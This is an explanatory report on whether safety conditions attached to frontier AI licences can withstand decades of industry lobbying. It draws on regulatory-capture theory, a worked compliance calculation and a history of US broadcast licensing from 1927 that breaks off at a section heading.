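# Will safety conditions attached to frontier AI licences survive decades of industry pressure?

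## Licences, safety conditions and what it means for them to last

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Nuclear power stations, television stations and hydroelectric dams all need one, and governments nearly always attach conditions, which are duties a company must meet to get or keep the licence. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly advocated licences for powerful AI models, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Several later proposals would let companies train or release the most capable models only while they met set safety conditions. These conditions would have to hold for decades, during which the rich companies they restrain could ask for looser ones.

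The question matters in December 2026 because Congress is considering three bills, one still a draft, that would let the government block dangerous frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one of them, the MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. Since June, the executive branch has also controlled some releases without a licensing law, through export controls and a nominally voluntary review framework that the Center for American Progress calls de facto licensing. The administration had not published that framework as of mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

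### What counts as a licence

Local, state and federal agencies in the United States issue millions of permits, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit, whatever it is called, as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, authorised by statute and open to review in court, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, defines a "license" more broadly, to include certificates, registrations and charters. It also includes statutory exemptions, which Biber and Ruhl distinguish from permits. "Licensing" in the Act covers renewing, modifying, conditioning and revoking a licence as well as granting one, so changing a condition is legally the same kind of action as issuing a new licence.

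Permits range from general to specific. Under a general permit, the agency approves a class of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the class may go ahead unless the agency objects. Under a specific permit, an applicant may not start until the agency has examined their case. A rule that let any AI developer release a model after filing a safety plan would be near the general end, and a rule that required approval for each model would be at the specific end. Biber and Ruhl recommend specific permits where the possible harm is large and varies a lot from case to case, which is roughly what advocates of AI licensing believe about frontier models.

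Governments can also get the effect of a licence by other means. Export controls can keep a model off the market until its developer satisfies officials, and a government that buys AI services can refuse untested ones. A conditional access regime is any arrangement that lets a developer train, deploy or sell a model only while it meets specified conditions, whether or not anyone calls it a licence.

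### Why governments attach conditions

Britain's nuclear licences illustrate almost every part of a system of safety conditions. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965, in its sections on *Nuclear site licences*, requires the regulator to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety when it grants a licence. The regulator may add, vary or revoke conditions at any time afterwards, and it may revoke the licence itself. If a condition is breached, the company and the person on the site who breached it both commit a crime. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) gives 36 as the usual number of standard conditions. These allow the regulator to impose hold points, which are stages the company cannot pass without fresh consent.

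Licensing lets a regulator learn what a company is doing, since the company has to hand over information to get a licence. The regulator can also fit the duties to the particular plant or firm. Once it has granted the licence, it knows who is doing the dangerous activity and what standard they have to meet, which makes violations much easier to find. The reasoning in broadcasting was closer to a bargain. *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (Brotman, 2017) explains that Congress gave each station exclusive use of a scarce channel and required it to serve the public interest in return.

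A general law, such as a ban on fraud, applies to everyone, and the state mostly acts on it after something has gone wrong, while the accused firm keeps trading. A company that needs a licence must instead wait until the regulator is satisfied. *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C* explains that in 2022 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation found two outstanding matters in the application for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, and withheld the licence until it was satisfied on both. The regulator did not have to prove that the company had harmed anyone.

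A voluntary promise gives the state even less leverage than a general law does, because the company that made the promise can drop it. Twenty leading AI companies signed safety commitments of this kind in Seoul in 2024. Just Security writes that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". In practice, though, the distinction between voluntary commitments and licensing can blur. When the White House drafted its 2026 order on reviewing models before release, the more legally revealing worry, according to Lawfare, was that a voluntary system could become a licensing regime.

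A regulator has the most influence over a company before it grants the licence. Once a power station supplies a million homes, or thousands of businesses use a model, revoking the licence also hurts customers, so the regulator will hesitate. One answer is to set hold points, which let the regulator withhold permission again at each later stage.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein attacked this power in the 1990s, and *The Permit Power Revisited* (Ruhl and Biber, 2014) defends permits but accepts his description of it as "an enormous power in the state". Another objection is that permits favour large, established companies. Much of the cost of getting a permit is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms, and a company that already holds a permit usually finds renewal easier than a newcomer finds a first application. A large AI developer might well want to keep a licensing system, because it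 keeps rivals out, but remove the safety conditions inside it.

### Four tests of survival

A safety condition survives if it is still legally binding, someone still checks whether companies comply, the regulator still acts when they do not, and officials still use the condition for the purpose lawmakers gave it. Remaining in the statute book is not enough, because a condition can stay there long after it has stopped having any effect.

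A licence condition can remain legally binding while hardly anyone checks compliance, as with American broadcasters' duty to serve the public interest. The Federal Communications Commission moved to a postcard-sized renewal form that requires minimal information about that duty, according to Brotman, and has historically granted renewals with few exceptions.

Enforcement is the hardest of these to judge from records. If a regulator has punished nobody for ten years, its licensees may be complying, or it may have stopped checking, so a count of penalties means little without a count of inspections.

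A condition can survive even if its wording changes. If the British regulator rewrites a nuclear condition to account for a new type of reactor, the condition has survived and arguably improved. Some conditions deserve to end because the dangers they guard against have disappeared, and lawmakers who repeal them may be doing their job rather than giving in to a lobby.

### How conditions end

Suppose a licence condition requires an outside laboratory to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The condition could end in any of seven ways.

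| Ending | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Lawmakers or the regulator strike the condition out. | Congress deletes the testing duty in a budget bill. |
| Expiry | The condition reaches its end date and nobody renews it. | The duty lapses after ten years while Congress argues about something else. |
| Waiver | The regulator openly excuses a particular company or release. | A developer gets leave to skip the test for a model that the army wants quickly. |
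| Non-enforcement | The duty stands and the regulator does nothing about breaches. | Inspectors find three untested releases, and no penalty follows. |
| Dilution | Lawmakers or the regulator keep the duty and lower what it demands. | A two-page questionnaire that the developer fills in now counts as a test. |
| Drift | The text stays the same while the world changes around it. | The duty covers models above a set amount of computing power, and developers learn to build equally dangerous ones below it. |
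| Reuse for another purpose | Officials or companies turn the condition to a different end. | Officials hold up approval for a developer whose chatbot mocks the president. |

Real cases do not always fit a single row. Under the US programme that protects wetlands and other waters, regulators have occasionally given surface coal mines their permits after the fact. Biber and Ruhl observe that this avoided a political fight but may have greatly weakened the programme's power to deter. It is probably part waiver and part non-enforcement. They also warn that political resistance can push an agency towards general permits that in effect lower the standard, which is a form of dilution that requires no change to the statute.

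Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, illustrate drift with the US minimum wage, which Congress has not indexed to inflation and which therefore loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. In their account, people deliberately hold the rules in place. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, also include drift that nobody intends, where lawmakers lack the votes or have other priorities. One of their examples of drift is a regulator whose inspectors do not grow in number with the activity they inspect. The wider definition suits licences better, since a safety condition that no longer covers the dangerous models is equally useless whatever the motive. Drift also appeals to opponents of a popular rule, because blocking an update is generally easier than passing one and harder for the public to trace to anyone.

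Researchers call this kind of reuse "conversion". Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but Hacker and colleagues describe how corporations then persuaded federal courts that organising a union was itself "in restraint of trade". The law was binding and courts enforced it, so it would have passed three of the four tests.

### Triggers, sunsets and monitors

Lawmakers who write a licensing law today decide what triggers enforcement, when the powers expire and who checks compliance, even though they have no say over who governs in 2050.

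An enforcement trigger is an event or finding that requires or allows a regulator to act against a licensee. If the law allows the regulator to suspend a licence after a failed safety test, a company that fails can lobby the regulator not to. If the law requires suspension, the company has to dispute the finding or get the law changed, and both are harder to do quietly. The British nuclear statute requires the regulator to attach safety conditions to a new licence but lets it decide whether to revoke the licence later.

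A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless lawmakers or officials renew it. Its effect depends on what expires. General permits under the US Clean Water Act have a five-year limit, and the agency can let one lapse without following any procedure, so a company loses its permission if the agency delays renewal. If the regulator's power to impose conditions had the same limit, delay would instead free the company from those conditions. British nuclear licences have no end date and rely on a reopener, a clause that lets the regulator change the conditions while the licence is in force.

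A monitoring body checks compliance, and may be the regulator's inspectors, an auditor whom the company hires, another agency, or the public. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a proposed safety gate before each frontier release. It concluded that the gate would be only as binding as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, allowed. It added that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Two of the bills in Congress nevertheless rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Public monitors can also have financial ties to the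 companies they oversee. The British nuclear regulator, for example, recovers its costs from the companies that hold or apply for its licences.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No AI licence condition has existed for thirty years, so evidence about whether such conditions last has to come from elsewhere, and each kind of evidence has a different weakness.

Theories of regulation explain why capture, the steering of regulation towards the industry's interest and away from the public's, might happen and where to expect it, but not how common it is. Case histories follow one industry for decades and can show the order of events, from who asked for a change and who agreed to it to what the inspectors did next. Statistical studies come closest to giving odds. They often estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a rule in force at the start of a year ends during that year. Small differences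 in this rate matter a lot over long periods. A constant rate of 2% a year would leave about 55% of rules in force after thirty years, while a rate of 5% would leave about 21%. These studies are likely to overstate how long rules survive, because they need a date for each ending, and drift and non-enforcement, unlike repeal and expiry, usually have none.

Experiments are better at isolating a cause. If researchers randomly assign some auditors to be paid by the company they inspect and others to be paid from a common fund, they can attribute differences in the auditors' reports to the source of payment. But experiments cover a narrow setting and a short period, rarely long enough for an industry to adapt. The record of AI rules concerns the relevant companies and technology, but it covers only about three years. That a condition took effect in 2025 and is still in force in 2026 is weak evidence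 that it will last.

Case histories also have a selection problem, because scholars and journalists study famous failures more than quiet successes. If governments set 100 conditions and 10 collapsed, historians might write about eight of the collapses, because a disaster or scandal drew their attention, and four of the 90 conditions that kept working. Anyone who read all twelve histories would conclude that two in three conditions fail, when the true figure is one in ten.

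Galvin and Hacker wanted to know how drift affects later politics, so they picked four policies that had all drifted over long periods, in fields that other scholars had already covered well. They added a brief fifth case of milder drift. This design suits their question, but it cannot show what share of policies drift.

Some of the bias runs the other way. Drift tends to be gradual and relatively hidden, so a few of the apparent quiet successes are probably failures that nobody has noticed. Conditions that lawmakers drop before a bill passes also never enter the sample. CSIS found that lawmakers took compulsory third-party evaluation out of New York's RAISE Act and California's S.B. 53 before either became law, so any later count of how well those two laws lasted will leave out a duty that met fierce opposition in New York. The best protection against these biases is to start with a complete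 list, such as every condition in one class of licence in a given year, and follow each one forward regardless of its outcome. A history that begins with a scandal can show how a condition failed, but it is poor evidence of how often conditions fail.

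## What theories of regulation predict

Theories of regulation fall roughly into two camps. One holds that an industry's steady interest in looser rules gradually weakens them, and the other that lawmakers can design a rule so that later politicians find it hard to undo. This section compares what each camp predicts, after thirty years, for the requirement discussed earlier that an outside laboratory test each new AI model for biological-weapons risk.

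### Why pressure might wear a condition down

The political scientist Marver Bernstein described the life cycle of regulatory agencies in a chapter of *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) recounts it. A reform movement wins the agency, which regulates vigorously when young but gives in to the companies it oversees as it ages. On this account, the testing duty would be strict at first. Thirty years later it would probably still be in the licence, but officials would no longer enforce it against anyone important.

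Weingast objected that this account lacks a mechanism, since age alone does not make an agency friendlier to industry. He suggested that the movement that got the law passed loses interest, while the industry does not. Once the industry is the only group that rewards politicians for their decisions on the subject, politicians respond to it alone.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose the testing duty costs five developers $200 million a year each and is worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The public gains $3 billion a year and the developers lose $1 billion. But hardly anyone will spend a week lobbying for $10, particularly when they would benefit equally from other people's lobbying. A developer could spend $50 million on lobbyists and still come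 out well ahead if it won. Melnick, a political scientist, makes the same argument about clean air, which benefits each citizen slightly while relatively few companies bear the costs of regulation.

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) describes regulation as a market in which industries get what they want from the state by supplying political parties with votes and resources. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. Voters have little reason to study any single rule, because each one costs them little and they have to choose between parties on many issues at once. If a politician refused favours to ten large industries, all ten would work to elect someone more obliging. Stigler concluded that, in general, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit.

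In George Stigler's 1971 account, an industry usually wants protection from new rivals rather than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms that took a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had by then not let in a new trunk airline since 1938. The number of licensed interstate road carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, even though trucking freight grew immensely. On this view, large AI developers would defend the licence itself, but its testing duty would survive only if it hurt newcomers more than it hurt the large developers.

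Stigler also found that private interests shaped rules with a public purpose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which protects roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most, and looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half the variation. One of them was road quality, so the limits still partly reflected their public purpose.

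His other main test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, was much weaker. He acknowledged that more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. Another ProMarket article, written for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming as the first of the paper's five core weaknesses.

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) formalised the argument and showed that the winning group's gains are limited because using the political process is costly. Each concession pleases a few firms and annoys some of the public, so an official who wants support from both will stop conceding when the next concession would lose as much support as it gained. In that model, officials would probably weaken the testing duty rather than repeal it, because repeal would attract attention, while a shorter and easier test would give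 the developers most of what they wanted.

Peltzman later took a less absolute view than Stigler's, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He noted that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can favour large firms. His examples were the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks disappeared. An expensive AI test could therefore last thirty years partly because the biggest developers had come to like it.

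### Who pays and who benefits

Olson's logic does not easily explain why governments pass clean-air laws. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose 1980 book DeLong reviewed in *Models of Regulation* (1982), thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. He expected the politics of a rule to depend on how widely it spreads its costs and its benefits.

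| | Many people benefit | A small group benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **A small group pays** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

The testing duty is entrepreneurial politics, since a handful of companies pay for it and everyone else benefits slightly. Such a law needs a campaigner or an ambitious politician to rouse the public long enough to pass it, and the law is in danger once public attention fades. The licence itself may be closer to client politics, because it shelters existing developers from competition at the expense of customers who barely notice.

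Wilson also gave more weight than Stigler did to the people inside agencies, whose professional training and fear of scandal affect how they use their discretion. A regulator staffed by biosecurity specialists might keep a demanding test for reasons that have little to do with lobbying.

An industry also has the advantage of knowing more than its regulators. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out what a company knows. When the agency discovers something that would cost the company money if disclosed, the company will pay the agency up to that amount to keep quiet. The legislature can respond by reducing what the company gains from secrecy, for example by letting it keep less of any profit it makes from lower costs.

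In a working-paper summary of the same model, Laffont and Tirole reject Stigler's idea that the group willing to pay most captures the regulator. They argue that an industry that gains from inefficient regulation has more power when the legislature knows much less than the industry does. The testing duty should therefore erode fastest if only the developer and the regulator see the results, and more slowly if Congress sees them too, because the two would have less to hide.

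### Why a condition might last

In 1987 Weingast, Mathew McCubbins and Roger Noll argued that legislators can use procedure to bind the officials who come after them. Congress cannot watch an agency every day, but it can require the agency to announce its plans, hear objections and defend its decisions in court. Spiller and Tommasi (2004) explain in *The Institutions of Regulation* that, under the Administrative Procedure Act, interested groups take part in the agency's decision and members of Congress can step in before it carries out something they dislike. A regulator that had to hold a public hearing before waiving the testing duty would find it hard to favour a developer without anyone noticing.

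Procedures of this kind slow improvements as well as concessions, so they protect a condition from repeal better than from drift. Their effect also depends on who takes part. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of the fees paid to doctors by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The theory predicted that the agency would respond most to the doctors whom the reform was meant to help, but it responded more to those who expected their fees to fall.

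Britain has relied on a different kind of protection, licences based on contract law. A British government normally controls Parliament and can rewrite any procedure that gets in its way, so Spiller and Tommasi argue that procedural rules do little to bind the next government. Licences based on contract law can bind it better because neither side can change a contract alone. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, trace the strength of the British telecoms licence to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. They think this commitment can outlast a change of ministers or regulators, so long as changes in government are not long-term, which is a significant qualification over a thirty-year period.

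Such licences protect companies from governments that would hold prices down after the companies have invested. A telephone company cannot dig up its cables and sell them for what they cost, so once it has laid them, it will carry on as long as it covers its running costs. A government can therefore please voters by keeping prices low, and companies that foresee this do not invest. Azurix did invest, paying almost $440 million in 1999 for the right to supply water in the province of Buenos Aires. Two years later it decided to give up the concession, complaining that the province had broken its promises about revenue.

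*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Many different procedures could produce satisfactory results as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Companies did not make long-term investments without that restraint, and in some countries only inflexible rules could provide it.

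Here the state commits itself to the company, whereas a safety condition has to hold the company to a duty to the public. A contract-like licence would stop a future regulator from dropping the testing duty on its own, but the regulator and the developer could still agree to drop it, and the developer could veto any stricter test. Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (1992) acknowledges that limiting a regulator's discretion makes it harder to respond to new products and technologies. It also warns that Jamaica's telecoms licence, with its very high assured return and long monopoly, might tempt a later government to renegotiate. Because AI changes so quickly, the British nuclear regulator's power to vary conditions at any time looks safer, provided that the regulator wants to use it well.

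Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, argues that a reform's survival depends less on its legal form than on its allies. His *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows reforms in areas including taxation, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading after they became law. These reforms are a good comparison for safety conditions because, as Kelman (2008) points out in *How to sustain reforms*, they were meant to benefit the general public and lacked powerful interest groups behind them. Patashnik argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of interests and put a new one in its place.

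In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he said that a durable policy creates groups with a stake in it, encourages consumers or companies to make investments they cannot easily reverse, and tends to divide its opponents. His main example of partial success was the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, which its opponents failed to repeal. The popular ban on charging sick people higher premiums survived, but the unpopular requirement to buy insurance and several cost controls that economists had thought essential did not. A safety law could likewise keep the provisions that voters or companies like and lose those that impose restrictions.

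Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, advise analysts to ask, before a law passes, whether it will strengthen or undermine its own support. The testing duty might well create supporters. Testing laboratories would hire staff to do the tests, and hospitals or banks might start to insist on a tested model. But the laboratories' income would depend on the number of tests, not on how hard they were to pass, so their support might keep the duty in the licence while the test became easier.

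Patashnik also told the Niskanen Center that dental benefits for pensioners can safely expire after a few years, because a well-organized group will demand their renewal. If a programme's beneficiaries are scattered, he would make it as permanent as possible and have it last at least a decade. By that reasoning, a sunset clause is a poor choice for an AI safety condition.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, question how common capture is. As Wallach notes in a review, the book observes that most people who allege capture do not try to prove a specific causal claim. To prove capture, they would have to show that a decision went against the public interest and that the industry's efforts caused it. A regulator who agrees with a company may have found its evidence convincing.

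In their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, in which regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, in which it does some good but less than it could. They suspect the strong form is far less common. If industry pressure made the testing duty half as demanding but it still caught some dangerous models, they would call that weak capture and try to repair it. The distinction is useful but harder to apply to rare catastrophes, because a diluted test might look adequate for decades and then miss the one model it was supposed to catch.

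### What would tell the theories apart

The two camps agree on a good deal. Patashnik's warning sign for a fragile policy, scattered beneficiaries and concentrated losses, also defines what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. They disagree about whether a rule's design makes much difference once an industry has a strong reason to undo it. One could test this by comparing conditions that cost the same companies similar amounts but differ in design, over years when the public paid little attention. If conditions with compulsory hearings and organised supporters eroded as fast as those without, the evidence would favour Stigler's side.

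The theories can also be tested by when regulation weakens. Bernstein's theory implies that regulation weakens as an agency ages, while Patashnik says that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. Weingast expected strictness to rise and fall with public attention, so that even a captured agency could recover. He cited the Federal Trade Commission, which returned to antitrust and consumer protection after years of shielding small businesses from competition.

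Bernstein and Patashnik could still both be right, because they describe different kinds of failure. Patashnik's evidence on timing concerns laws that Congress ends or changes, while Bernstein was interested in how agencies behave. A testing duty might become less likely to be repealed each year because fewer inspectors enforced it, and someone who looked only at repeal dates would mistake that for success.

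Weingast argued that a single period is easy to misread, and that researchers can tell competing explanations of regulation apart only by following who benefits over an agency's whole life. Stigler's evidence that regulation favoured the railways came from decades after Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, so it could not show whether the railways had designed the commission for themselves or taken it over later. The economists Spann and Erickson studied the commission's first years and found that prices for short journeys fell while those for long journeys rose, with a net loss to the economy. They took this as proof that the railways had been in charge from the start. Weingast replied that the farmers who had campaigned for regulation may well have gained from the cheaper short journeys.

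Weingast then ran his own test on five areas of regulation, including workplace safety and nuclear power. He reasoned that serving unorganised groups costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so he used agency budgets to infer whom Congress wanted each agency to serve. His theory of political cycles fitted best in four of the five areas, but none of the theories fitted the Food and Drug Administration. He called the results preliminary, and budgets are an indirect measure of whom an agency helps.

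### When a company complies

Lobbying is only one way for a company to escape a condition. It can also break it and accept the risk. A company that cares only about money will comply if

C < (p × F) + (r × V)

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance of a fine, F is the size of the fine, r is the chance of losing the licence and V is what the licence is worth to the company.

Suppose the testing duty costs a developer $200 million. The fine for ignoring it is $365 million, the chance of having to pay is 10%, and the regulator never revokes licences. The expected penalty is $36.5 million, so the developer saves $163.5 million on average by breaking the rule. To remove that incentive with fines alone, the government would have to raise the fine above $2 billion or the chance of paying it to about 55%.

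A 2% chance of losing a licence worth $20 billion adds $400 million to the expected penalty, bringing it to $436.5 million, so the developer complies. Any chance of revocation above about 0.8% would be enough.

The same calculation shows what lobbying is worth. If the developer persuaded officials to be more lenient, and the chance of revocation fell from 2% to 0.5%, the expected penalty would drop to $136.5 million. Breaking the rule would then be $63.5 million cheaper than obeying it, even though the licence terms and the fine had not changed.

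Real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and some managers obey the law because they think they should. If individuals as well as the company can be prosecuted for a breach, as under Britain's nuclear licences, a manager may refuse to take a risk that would suit the shareholders. Even so, the inequality explains why a large fine can fail to deter a company with far more money at stake.

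### Why revocation is hard to threaten

The 2% chance of revocation in the example is a guess about what a regulator would do. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, it would have to revoke the licence in one of every five cases it catches, and the developer has to believe that it would.

The regulator makes that choice after the violation has happened. Revocation would harm customers immediately, while its main benefit, greater caution among other companies, would come later and be hard to see, so officials would probably look for a reason to settle. A developer that expects this can treat the chance of revocation as zero and leave the $20 billion out of its calculation.

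Commercial success weakens the threat of revocation. If the licence came to be worth $200 billion, a less than 0.1% chance of losing it would in theory be enough to secure compliance. But a licence usually becomes more valuable because more people depend on the service, and that dependence makes a regulator less willing to stop the service.

Wilson's account of how officials behave supports this. He thought that agencies are often mainly concerned with avoiding a catastrophe, and that their decisions depend partly on what they count as one. For the Food and Drug Administration, it was approving a drug that turned out to be dangerous. DeLong reports that for the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Federal Maritime Commission, it was the bankruptcy of a major carrier. An AI regulator that saw bankruptcy the same way would be very unlikely to put a leading developer out of business on purpose. Licence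 revocation has been rare even in American broadcasting, where viewers could usually watch another station instead.

The threat of a penalty is more credible if the penalty hurts the owners but leaves the service running. Spiller and Tommasi point out that when a utility goes bankrupt, its assets pass to its creditors, who have good reason to keep operating them. A regulator that could transfer a licence to another operator would have less to fear from revoking it. It could also leave the current model on the market and refuse permission for the next one, as a hold point allows. Suppose such a delay would cost the developer $3 billion, and the regulator would impose it for eight in ten of the violations it caught. If it caught one violation in ten, the expected cost of the delay would be $240 million, more than the $200 million cost of the test, even before any fine.

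## Case history: broadcasting licences, 1927 to 2026

Since 1927 American broadcasters have had to serve the public interest in return for their licences. Congress has never repealed that duty, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces it, has dropped most of the specific rules that told stations what it required. In television, the FCC stopped routinely checking programmes several years before it dropped the rules. In 2026 it invoked the duty against one of the country's largest networks.

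### An undefined duty

Congress took control of radio because stations were interfering with one another's signals. A 1912 law let the Secretary of Commerce issue licences but not refuse them, and courts ruled that he could not limit a station's power or hours. By 1927 the country had 681 stations. Religious groups, educators and labour activists wanted a law that made stations sell airtime to anyone, while the stations wanted to control what they broadcast. The Radio Act of 1927 gave the stations that control and required them to serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity" (Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*). The Communications Act of 1934 kept both provisions and created the FCC.

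Congress did not define the phrase in either Act. One explanation, which Brotman repeats, is that the drafters had reached an impasse when a young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission suggested the phrase from that agency's statute.

The first regulators enforced the duty. The Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, refused to renew the licence of KFKB, a Kansas station whose owner prescribed medicines over the air. In 1931 a federal appeals court agreed that the commission could judge a station by its past programmes. The FCC was less demanding in its first decade. It renewed licences in batches, after reviews by its engineers, lawyers and accountants that did not cover the programmes.

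In 1946 the FCC published the Blue Book, a report on what it would look for when renewing licences: live local programmes, discussion of public affairs, restraint in advertising, and unsponsored programmes for minority tastes. The commissioners never ratified or rejected it, so it had no legal force. In a 1960 policy statement, the FCC listed fourteen elements of good service, including children's, farming and sports programmes, but said the list was not a fixed formula. In 1965 and 1966 it revised its renewal forms to ask every station for details of its non-entertainment programmes.

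The main conditions that grew out of the general duty, or that Congress set beside it, had different legal sources and met different fates.

| Condition | Source | Check | Penalty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the public interest | Acts of 1927 and 1934 | Full renewal file until 1981, then a postcard, some audits and complaints | Fine, short renewal, refusal or revocation | In force |
| Blue Book standards | FCC report, 1946 | Review at renewal | None of its own | Never binding |
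| Fairness Doctrine | FCC policy, 1949 | Complaints and review at renewal | Order to give airtime, or trouble at renewal | FCC abolished it in 1987 |
| Ascertainment of community needs | FCC policy, with a formal guide from 1971 | Renewal file, later the station's public file | Trouble at renewal | FCC dropped it for radio in 1981 and television in 1984 |
| Programme guidelines and logs | FCC rules | Sample of logs at renewal | Review by the full Commission | FCC dropped them for radio in 1981 and television in 1984 |
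| Three hours a week of children's programmes | Act of 1990 and FCC guideline of 1996 | Station reports and review at renewal | Review by the full Commission | FCC loosened it in 2019 |
| Equal opportunities for candidates | Act of 1934 | Complaints from rival candidates | Order to give airtime, or a fine | In force, with exemptions |
| Limits on indecency | Criminal statute and FCC rules | Complaints from the audience | Fine or prosecution | In force |
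| Public file | FCC rules | Inspections and public access | Fine | In force, now online |

### A trigger that cost little to pull

The FCC rarely had to threaten a licence to make its programme guidelines work. *The FCC's New Equation for Radio Programming* (Haines, 1981) explains that FCC staff could renew a licence on their own authority if an AM station gave at least 8% of its airtime to news, public affairs and other non-entertainment programmes, or an FM station 6%. If a station fell short, the staff had to send its application to the commissioners, who might still renew it. Most stations preferred to meet the percentage rather than risk a review that could attract challengers. *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites press estimates that stations had spent between $100,000 and $1.5 million defending their licences.

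Unlike revoking a licence, sending a file to the commissioners took nothing away from listeners, so officials had little reason to hesitate. But an AM station could meet the guidelines with just 2% news and 6% religious programmes, and Haines adds that the FCC did not enforce them vigorously.

Companies delivered much less than they promised in order to win a licence. When several applicants wanted the same channel, the FCC compared their programme plans and gave weight to live local programmes. *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing* (Gold, 1980) cites a sample of 35 such cases between 1952 and 1965. On average, the winners had promised to fill 31.5% of their airtime with live local programmes but delivered 11.8%.

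Ascertainment was a procedural requirement that stations ask community leaders and members of the public about local problems and then plan programmes in response. Some television stations called this an empty and costly formality, while many community leaders found it useful.

### The Fairness Doctrine

The Fairness Doctrine was the best known of the FCC's conditions. From 1949, it required stations to devote reasonable time to controversial public issues and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The FCC at first considered compliance as part of a station's overall record at renewal. In the 1960s it also began to judge individual complaints, which involved it much more closely in what stations broadcast.

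Red Lion Broadcasting, a Pennsylvania company, refused to let the writer Fred Cook reply to a personal attack on him. In 1969 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fairness doctrine. It reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, the government could require a licensee to air views that would otherwise go unheard.

The doctrine lasted another eighteen years. Broadcasters complained that it discouraged them from covering controversy at all, and in 1985 the FCC, whose new commissioners preferred to rely on competition, agreed. A federal appeals court then ruled that the FCC had the authority to rescind the doctrine. Congress passed a bill to write it into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. The FCC abolished the doctrine in 1987, although the Supreme Court had not overruled *Red Lion*. The doctrine was vulnerable because it rested on agency policy, which a majority of the commissioners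 could abolish unless its defenders won a new statute.

### Viewers as inspectors

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, broadcast a programme urging racial segregation and refused to air the views of civil rights activists. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and others asked to contest the renewal of its licence. At the time, the FCC heard only parties who could show signal interference or economic injury, which in practice meant other businesses. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that responsible representatives of the listening public could also take part. The FCC renewed WLBT's licence anyway, and the court overturned that renewal in 1969.

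Other groups soon used the new right. GAO found that the FCC division in charge of renewals handled an average of three petitions and objections a year from 1967 to 1969, and 56 a year from 1970 to 1977. They most often concerned employment discrimination. About 90% of the allegations were dismissed or withdrawn without a formal hearing, but a petition could still change a station's behaviour. Of 527 station managers who answered GAO's survey, 24 had made agreements with citizen groups, and 14 of the 24 thought they had definitely or probably needed one to avoid or settle a petition.

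An FCC official told GAO that groups often based a petition on one issue to bargain over another. One broadcaster agreed to set up a scholarship fund to train women in broadcasting, which the FCC had no power to order. Most of these bargains probably did some good. They were also an early sign that a broad duty and an expensive renewal process together let people extract concessions that no rule requires.

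### The checks go first

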